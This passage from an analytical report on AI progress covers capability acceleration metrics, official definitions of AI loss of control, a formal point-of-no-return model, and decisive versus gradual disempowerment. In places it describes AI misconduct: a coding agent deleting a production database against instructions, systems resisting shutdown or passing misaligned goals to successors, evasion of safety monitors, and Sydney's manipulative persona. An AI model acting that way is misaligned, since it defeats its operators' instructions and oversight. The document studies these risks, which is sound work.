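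Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar change in Epoch's own index. The best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as it had in the two years before. It also found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024.

A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested the shape of the curve more carefully. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and a score from the programming benchmark WeirdML. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. To avoid favouring curves that only matched known data, the study fitted each one to data from earlier AI models and checked how well it predicted the next six months of releases, then added a data point and repeated the test.

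On every metric except WeirdML, the researchers found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The best fit is two straight lines, which describe a speed that changed once and then held steady. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the continuing acceleration that a singularity would need. But several curves that keep bending upwards predicted individual metrics almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. As with the exponents of 1 and 1.1 in the growth equation, a few years of data can't distinguish between curves that later diverge widely.

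WeirdML showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their training on this setup. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. Still, the result fits a broader limitation of the study. The metrics that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. This makes them good targets for *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

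Test scores can also overstate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular programming benchmark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve. If testers run out of hard enough tasks, a real acceleration could look like a plateau.

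### Research productivity

Capability scores reveal an acceleration only after a developer has built the better model. To detect recursive self-improvement earlier, one can ask researchers directly how much AI is speeding up the work that leads to the next model. In a July 2026 note, METR cited self-reported productivity gains of about two times in its own survey work and about four times in Anthropic's report on its model Mythos Preview. Both METR and Anthropic had urged a great deal of caution about their figures, and METR repeated the warning in the note.

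Acceleration is hard to measure partly because speeding up an activity may not speed up research to the same degree. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as many lines of code to its projects, but lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Even doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't double the pace of progress if experiments still had to wait for computing power. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the gains were noticeable but probably too small to cause a large acceleration.

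An experiment comparing researchers with and without AI would be better, but is difficult to run. METR therefore proposed comparing what the same amount of money buys from people and from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents tend to make quick gains on a small budget and then stall, while people keep finding improvements. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the two make equal progress. Agents make more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

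METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that cutting training time by 1 percent takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. It then ran six expensive agent experiments, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At $2,500 per percentage point, even the best agents fell behind people after cutting training time by a little over 1 percent.

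The differences between models were clearer than the exact dollar figures. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR repeated the measurements, their final programs were no faster than the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements, although METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70 percent of the best models' changes. METR concluded that agents working alone were not having dramatic effects on NanoGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so that conclusion may be out of date.

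The method has weaknesses that could bias the result in either direction. METR's setup let agents spend heavily on experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. An agent might also have seen the contest's solutions in training, which would make it look more inventive than it is. The test doesn't cover people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use AI now. The measure still has a useful endpoint, which is when agents keep outperforming people at every budget and there is no crossing point. If this were true throughout frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of fully automated AI research.

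The most direct look inside a company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators had extensive access, and Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

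*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), written by an outside reader, redraws the capability graph that METR could publish. It tentatively accepts METR's view that progress is now about twice as fast, but finds that other explanations also fit the data well. For example, progress might have made one large jump when Mythos arrived, then followed a slope about 1.6 times steeper than before. Anthropic has also been hiring, which would speed up research without any help from AI. The error bars are large enough that dprkay did not rule out noise.

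### Pretraining loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text the model has not seen, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. This average is the loss, or *log-perplexity*, and a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent.

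AI companies rarely publish this number. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's results since GPT-3.5, measured on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.7.

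Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the tenfold growth threshold and now works at METR, co-wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fits two connected straight lines to the losses of the published models, leaving out one that OpenAI had not released. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

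Nobody knows how much capability a given fall in loss adds, so a factor of seven does not mean that AI capability grew seven times as fast. The trend also can't continue for long. Starting from 0.76, a steady fall of 0.156 a year would reach zero in less than five years, and a loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty. The loss curve would therefore have to flatten even if capability were heading for a singularity.

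There is also a fairly ordinary explanation for the bend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Such a catch-up would produce a steep fall even if the research had advanced at a steady pace. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-4, the drop to 0.76 is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier slope. That is still an acceleration, but a much smaller one. This explanation is plausible, and data from one company can't rule it out.

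Ord raised a different concern, that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested its models on code, and newer models train more heavily on code, so they could improve on this test faster than they improve at predicting text in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that this accounts for the bend, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a reason to take Ord's concern seriously. In small-scale experiments, they found that better training data had contributed over three times as much to pretraining efficiency since 2019 as better models had. They avoided comparing models by their loss on a fixed text because the models had learned from different data.

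In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three sets of scores agreed closely, and his main results hardly depended on which one he used. This makes a large distortion from code less likely, but doesn't rule one out at OpenAI, whose training data are secret and whose test text comes from its own codebase.

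Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with his company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. Outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their loss figures, because each company tests on its own text. A developer can also shift its figure by changing the training mix or the test format. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text, however capable it is otherwise.

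Kaplan's most important objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
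| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise have nearly identical text-prediction losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum.

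Among the open models in Ivanov's sample, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as capability at the open frontier (52 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, someone who tracks only loss will miss about half of the progress.

The two kinds of measurement also show acceleration at different times. Capability scores began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and bent downwards only in early 2026. Anyone relying on the loss series would have missed the first acceleration. The series also gave the public no early warning of the second, because OpenAI published the numbers nine months after the bend.

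### What faster progress implies about control

There is strong evidence that AI progress has sped up in mathematics and programming, where several measures changed at about the same time and the result held under different ways of selecting the data. These measures aren't fully independent, because they use many of the same models and similar tasks. The evidence for a further acceleration in 2026 is weaker. Falling loss at OpenAI and METR's findings at Anthropic both suggest one, but the fall in loss has another credible explanation, and most of the evidence behind METR's findings is secret. None of the series can yet distinguish a faster exponential from the approach to a singularity, and there is no sign of explosive growth in the economy.

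These measurements are even less informative about control. Two companies could report the same capability scores and the same loss even if only one of them can see and stop everything its agents do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how well people oversee AI agents separately from how much research the agents perform and how the company divides its computing power. Kaplan wants companies to test whether models can evade safety monitors, alongside any measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as model performance.

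Growth measurements can help estimate how much time people have to prepare. Suppose that a safeguard has to be ready before AI systems can complete month-long tasks, and that today's systems can complete day-long tasks. The time horizon then has to double a little over four times. This takes about 30 months if each doubling takes seven months, but 13 to 17 months if each takes three to four. A safeguard that needs 18 months of work would be ready in time at the slower rate but too late at the faster one. Whether people could still correct the consequences of the delay depends on what they are able to do by then, which growth rates don't measure.

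## What makes a loss of control irreversible

Most writing about people's ability to correct an AI transition uses the term "loss of control". Its definitions range from a chatbot getting around one of its restrictions to human extinction. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, reports that early work treated loss of control as a threshold, so that a sufficiently capable system either stayed under human control or did not. More recent work, it says, treats loss of control as a matter of degree, based on how much harm it does and how long it lasts. An irreversibility definition depends on whether people can recover, and official definitions differ on whether recovery matters.

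### What the official definitions require

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This wording does not specify whether a very difficult recovery counts as a path. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", which includes a temporary loss of control if ending it is extremely costly.

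Neither edition requires a loss of control to be disastrous. An earlier version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), said that an irreversible loss of control of some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". An example might be a program that copies itself around the internet for ever but does little damage.

The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for AI companies to meet their legal obligations, defines loss of control more broadly, without requiring it to last. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the definition, which covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" as a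 contributing characteristic of systemic risks, not an essential one.

In 2025, scientists and AI company staff from several countries signed a statement at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote its definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "posing catastrophic and existential risks". This definition requires a grave threat, so the harmless self-copying program would not qualify, but it does not require the loss of control to be permanent.

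The broadest definition is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as loss of control. They include acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting a shutdown mechanism. Only the seventh, unpredictable behaviour, has to be harmful, and none has to persist.

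The definitions lead to different conclusions about a real incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

| Definition | Must recovery be difficult? | Must the threat be serious? | Does the deleted database count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2025 | Yes, with no clear path | No | No |
| Safety Report, 2026 | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | No | No |
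| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes, because the Code covers only systemic risks | Only on a literal reading |
| Shanghai statement | No | Yes, catastrophic and existential | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | Only for one of seven behaviours | Yes |

Stix and colleagues argue against reading the Code literally, since a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Their argument seems right, but it excludes the incident because the harm was small, not because people recovered easily.

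The bill's broad definition suits its purpose. The bill would have the US Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely incidents are, and minor failures are useful data. If used to date a dangerous transition, however, the definition would put the loss of control in the past. The 2026 Safety Report covers *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, but mostly leaves out *passive* loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control.

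### Apollo's scale of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these scenarios described an outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost.

Stix and colleagues plotted these 12 on a graph with two axes. *Severity* is how many people the event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm by stopping both the AI system and any process it has set going, such as an epidemic. It doesn't include how hard it is to restore the earlier state. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall without having to stand the fallen ones up again.

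From the graph they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, which they adapted from a threshold for national-level events in a US government risk assessment. The deleted database belongs here, and they do not consider it a loss of control.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take the affected systems offline.
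- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

The graph provides less evidence about persistence than it seems to. Because the scenarios rarely included a recovery time, Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes. Every point therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but permanent. Stix and colleagues recommend research on such cases.

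They also excluded human disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's influence over their own future, because its uncertain outcome did not suit their method. This is a serious omission for a definition based on irreversibility. People could permanently lose their influence while the economy grew, and a scale based on economic losses would register little or nothing. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes this possibility under "accidental" loss of control, a category that covers a society so dependent on AI that it can no longer collectively decide to switch it off.

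Stix and colleagues also describe a stage before any loss of control. In a *state of vulnerability*, an AI system has, or could get, all the capabilities, resources and permissions it would need to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be *misalignment*, meaning that the system pursues goals people did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Since nobody can rule out every malfunction in advance, Stix and colleagues conclude that a society in this state should expect a loss of control eventually, unless it can keep preventing one through safeguards such as monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do.

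Whether a loss of control is inevitable depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of losing control over a century. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 percent. A state of vulnerability is not yet a point of no return, because people may still be able to take back the permissions they gave AI systems.

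### Losing control without AI gaining it

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals must require some action. People who want the sun to rise do not control the sunrise, for example, because it happens without their doing anything.

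In their account, a person or group needs four things to be in control:

- They can set goals and change them later.
- They have a working *control loop*, which means that they can observe what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The people and systems they rely on pursue sufficiently compatible goals.

AI can damage any of these without being superintelligent or taking control itself. If people flood the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges may be unable to examine it all, which would make the courts less able to reach sound verdicts even though no AI system would be running them. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control at levels of AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

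Their definition fits gradual disempowerment much better than Apollo's scale does, and it includes the ability to change goals, which any correction requires. But it is too broad to date a transition by itself. One of their examples is an airline chatbot that offered discounts against company policy, which was not a historical turning point. They address this by saying that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. An airline can lose control of its discounts while its country keeps control of aviation. A point of no return for an AI transition concerns control at a much higher level, where people decide what AI systems may do and can change those decisions.

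### Impossible, too costly or too slow to undo

Gruetzemacher, who had earlier helped define transformative AI in terms of practically irreversible change, builds on the 2026 Safety Report's distinction between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. Governments need a plan for responding to the first kind, but can only try to prevent the second. He argues that preparation can make recovery possible, though still costly, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. For example, operators could give power stations physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

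Ending a loss of control could still cause enormous harm. Gruetzemacher's most extreme measures include shutting down electricity and industrial production, which would be catastrophic, to prevent something even worse. A government might be able to end a loss of control and reasonably decide not to.

The European Commission describes hard-to-reverse risks as ones that are permanent or that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". "Irreversible" can therefore mean that undoing a change is physically impossible, requires too much effort or too many resources, or takes too long to prevent the harm.

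The public release of a model's *weights* shows how much these meanings can differ. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, modify it and share copies.

The release is physically reversible, since the copies are on a finite number of drives and people could in principle delete them all. But they would struggle to confirm that they had found every copy, and a single forgotten drive is enough to restart the spread.

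Leaked model weights quickly become harder to recover. A company that uploads its weights by mistake and finds a dozen downloads an hour later might still recover every copy. Once thousands of people in many countries have copies, a recall would require searches of private computers on a scale that few governments could or would want to carry out.

Whether correction would take too long depends on what the model can do. Suppose it helps attackers exploit a flaw in widely used software within two weeks, but repairing the flaw everywhere takes six. The repair would work, but it would come a month too late. If the attackers needed three months instead, people could prevent the damage without recalling any copies of the model. The release would still be irreversible because recalling every copy would be impractical, but people could correct its consequences.

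Whether an open release of a model counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. It appears to match the EU Code's wording, because the developer can no longer modify or shut down the copies. It does not match the Safety Report's definition, which requires a model to be outside anyone's control, because each copy has an owner who may control it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill treats an open release as deployment, so developers of models above a computing threshold could not release them openly without taking part in the testing programme. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, which may deter a release but can't retrieve the copies afterwards.

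### A formal definition of the point of no return

Engineers have more precise ways to describe recovery. In the safety method that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, a controller keeps a system within limits called *safety constraints*, and leaving those limits counts as a loss of control. Their analysis focuses on simple systems with one controller, whereas an AI transition involves many companies and governments.

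Two branches of control mathematics suggest a more general definition. *Viability theory* identifies the states from which a system can stay within given limits. *Reachability analysis* identifies the states from which it can get to a target. To apply them to an AI transition, one has to specify five things:

- **The state, x**, is everything relevant at a given moment, such as which AI systems exist, what they have access to, and what people know and own.
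- **The available actions, U(x)**, are what people can actually do in that state. Cutting the power to a data centre belongs on the list only if someone can still reach the switch.
- **The acceptable states, A**, are the situations that count as a recovery.
- **The deadline, T**, is how much time people have to get there.
- **The required probability, p**, is how likely success has to be.

Reaching an acceptable state is not much use if the world leaves it again a week later. The target should therefore be the *viability kernel* of A, written K here. It contains the acceptable states from which people can keep the situation acceptable, for as long and as reliably as the definition demands. The recoverable set is then

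R(T, p) = { x : some plan reaches K within time T with probability at least p }

A plan is a rule for choosing among the available actions using only what people can observe at the time. The world passes the point of no return when it leaves R(T, p).

In a simplified example, a rogue program has spread across a company's servers. Each day a team can remove up to 100 copies, and each night the remaining copies double. The only acceptable state is zero copies, and once the program is gone, it does not come back.

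Working backwards from zero copies gives the recoverable set. The team can finish in one day if it starts with at most 100 copies. It can finish in two days if at most 100 remain after the first night's doubling, which means starting with at most 150. It can finish in three days if it starts with at most 175, and with no deadline it can finish if it starts with fewer than 200. If it starts with 200, it removes 100 each day and the other 100 double overnight, so it faces 200 again every morning.

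If the team finds 100 copies and starts work immediately, it finishes that day. If it first spends a day getting permission, it faces 200 copies the next morning and can't succeed with its current methods. If the copies tripled each night instead of doubling, recovery would become impossible at 150 copies rather than 200. If they still doubled but the team could remove 200 a day, that limit would rise to 400, so preparation can make an otherwise impossible recovery difficult but possible.

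Now suppose that each day's work has a 10 percent chance of failing completely, and that the team has two days.

| Copies at the start | Chance of removing them all within two days |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 99 percent |
| 51 to 100 | 90 percent |
| 101 to 150 | 81 percent |
| More than 150 | 0 |

If the company sets p, the required chance of success, at 95 percent, the situation leaves the recoverable set at 51 copies, when the team still has a 90 percent chance. With a high p, the boundary is therefore the edge of a safety margin, and people who have crossed it may well recover. "No return" has its ordinary meaning only if p is low. With p at 1 percent, the boundary in this example is at 150 copies. Anyone who says the world is near a point of no return should specify p.

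### Objections to the definition

The most basic objection is that irreversibility depends on whose ability to change course counts. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A government might have complete control over its AI systems, and so still be able to change course, while its citizens could never challenge those systems.

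One reply is to calculate a recoverable set for each named group. Counting everyone's combined abilities would make almost any situation recoverable, since all governments could in theory agree tomorrow to switch off their data centres. The available actions should therefore include an agreement only if people could realistically reach it before the deadline. Estimating this requires political judgement, so people will disagree, but about a specific question.

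The formal definition of loss of control does not depend on people having complete control to begin with. In the example, the team never controls what the rogue program does and needs only a plan that works often enough. This answers the objection from some critics that people never controlled complex systems and so have no control to lose.

People also disagree about which states are acceptable. A modest standard is that people are alive, free of catastrophe, and still able to revise earlier decisions. Gruetzemacher similarly proposes judging a recovery partly by whether it preserves humanity's options and the continuity of government. This standard is not neutral, because it would count some unpleasant but reformable governments as acceptable, and anyone who wanted to make an ideal society permanent would reject it. But it would let people with very different aims keep pursuing them, so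 it seems a better default than any detailed vision of the future. Researchers could also calculate the boundary under several standards. If the results were similar, the disagreement would matter little in practice.

Nobody can observe that a loss of control is permanent, because one that has lasted 50 years might end in the 51st. A claim with a finite deadline, such as 20 years, is easier to test, since observers can check whether people regained control in that time. If they did not, it may still be unclear whether they were unable to or never seriously tried.

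People can estimate whether a loss of control is reversible without waiting to see whether anyone reverses it. Before take-off, for example, an airline crew calculates the speed above which it should no longer try to stop, because the aircraft could run off the end of the runway. The calculation uses factors such as the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and the performance of the brakes, and it rests on extensive testing. Nobody has comparable data on how quickly people could regain control of advanced AI systems, so any estimate of which situations are recoverable would currently depend heavily on judgement.

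## How control could be lost quickly, and how it could be lost slowly

People could leave the recoverable set in a single disaster, or drift out of it through many changes that each seem manageable. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws this distinction for *existential* risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A *decisive* risk is the risk of one abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

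In a decisive scenario, the trouble starts in one system, spreads through everything connected to it and keeps accelerating because nothing counteracts it. In an accumulative scenario, many AI systems each disrupt their own part of society, and the damage grows where the disruptions interact. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Societies live with this until a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

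Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but she argues that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. Interconnection explains why a collapse would be global, but not why it would be permanent, and supply chains recovered after the pandemic. Her scenario is therefore more convincing about how a catastrophe could happen than about why nobody could recover from it.

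### AI research that outruns its overseers

Control could be lost quickly once AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. He expected the resulting recursive self-improvement to "utterly transform the economy". He thought it would be "hubris or insanity" to call the technology safe, but he also considered the technology one of the best ways for humanity to advance.

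Faster research makes each release a bigger improvement over the last. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months, and a company releases a model every six months. Each model can then handle tasks twice as long as the previous model could. If AI makes research four times as fast and the company keeps to its schedule, each model can handle tasks 16 times as long as the previous model could.

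Safety research has to keep up with the models. Suppose researchers spend three months studying the company's best model. By the time they finish, the company has a better one. At the original pace, the model they studied can handle tasks about 70 percent as long as the new model can. At the faster pace, the figure is 25 percent. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI can help with safety research too, but a company's leaders still need time to deliberate, and a legislature needs time to understand what it is regulating.

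Ord also warns that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. When people design each generation, they get a new chance to find and remove flaws. But a system that writes the training code for the next model could pass on its own goals. Suppose each generation has a 5 percent chance of developing a serious misalignment of its own. If people remove every flaw before building the next generation, the tenth has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned, compared with 40 percent if every misaligned system passes its flaw on.

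Bigger steps would also deprive society of the chance to learn from models of intermediate power. A model that could break into small companies' networks but not into power stations would do some harm, which would give the power stations a reason to improve their defences. If capability jumps past that level, the first serious warning could be an attack on the power stations.

Finally, a small lead could become decisive, and like Ord's other reasons, this doesn't require a singularity. In the example above, a three-month lead originally means handling tasks 1.4 times as long as a rival's, but after the speed-up it means four times as long. Ord thinks this would make one developer or system more likely to win outright.

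For people to lose control, a system also has to use its advantage against them. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), explains why one might. Training can produce a system that pursues high scores by any available means, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption. A system with an ordinary-sounding goal could therefore resist shutdown and compete with people for energy and raw materials, even if it were neither conscious nor hostile.

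Growiec and Prettner assume, rather than derive, that such a takeover would be irreversible because AI abilities would grow so much faster than human ones. People can shut down a system far more capable than they are if they still control its power supply and know they need to act. The assumption becomes more plausible once the system has copies in many places or controls the infrastructure that people would use against it.

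The evidence for this route is uneven. AI already speeds up AI research to some degree, but the later steps depend on how large that effect becomes and on whether developers can keep their systems aligned.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People might also hand over control voluntarily. Growiec and Prettner point out that companies save money by letting AI make decisions, and that those that keep slower human decision-makers fall behind their competitors. Armies have a similar incentive, since waiting for a person's approval slows them down in battle. If human decisions hold back growth, someone will always have a reason to let AI decide instead.

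Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this idea into a detailed account of the slow route. They begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems have always needed human work and thought to function, so they have had to meet at least some human needs. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

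In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. People earn money mainly by working, and their spending influences what producers make. If AI does the work, workers lose that income and have less influence on what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones, which AI might also be able to do. Expecting AI to replace workers could by itself speed up the change, because people have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear.

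Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may grow richer while their share of resources and decisions shrinks, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen in a booming economy if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. Wages might not give much warning. In a simplified model Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first stage of automation and collapse before machines have taken over every task.

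*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers only the absolute case of the slow route, in which AI displaces workers who then can't afford to survive. This case is easier to model, but it leaves out people who live comfortably but no longer have any say.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, and communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to lose out to others, which limited the harm an ideology could do. If AI systems create, select and pass on ideas among themselves, an ideology could spread even while ruining the people who live under it.

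A small early example of a persona spreading between AI models is "Sydney", which emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and was volatile and sometimes manipulative. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same persona. Sydney did little harm. It spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

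States depend on people for taxes, administration and security. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. AI could supply the revenue, do the paperwork and staff the security forces. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

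The comparison is limited, partly because established institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from taxpayers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. But Norway, like every existing state, also needs its citizens to teach, nurse, govern and defend the country, so there is no example of what happens when that need disappears too.

### Why each loss makes the next harder to resist

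An obvious response is to use one institution to repair the damage in another. If AI takes people's wages, for example, a government could tax the companies that profit and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people prosperous, but they argue that citizens would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. If it later ignored their wishes, they would have less leverage than they had as workers.

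Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of the money on lobbying and on making the change seem attractive. Citizens who want to resist would have fewer resources for a campaign, and a strike would achieve little if the employer could replace the strikers with software. In terms of the formal definition, fewer actions would remain available. The world could therefore pass a point of no return without any AI system escaping or refusing an order.

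People could lose control even if no AI system ever sought power. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked while the owners, under competitive pressure, asked for things that left people with less influence overall. *Signals in the Noise* describes a similar process inside organisations. As AI agents prove useful, their operators check the work less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over authority without meaning to. Aligning each system with its user's instructions wouldn't fix this.

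People might keep their influence by owning the machines, even if they no longer worked. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough in a period of rapid change, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting from a strong position. The example supports their doubt, although that loss took generations and the power passed to other people rather than to machines.

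### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, he says, model feedback that worsens disempowerment but not feedback that restrains it. Societies have often fought over new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike over issues that included AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier protesters.

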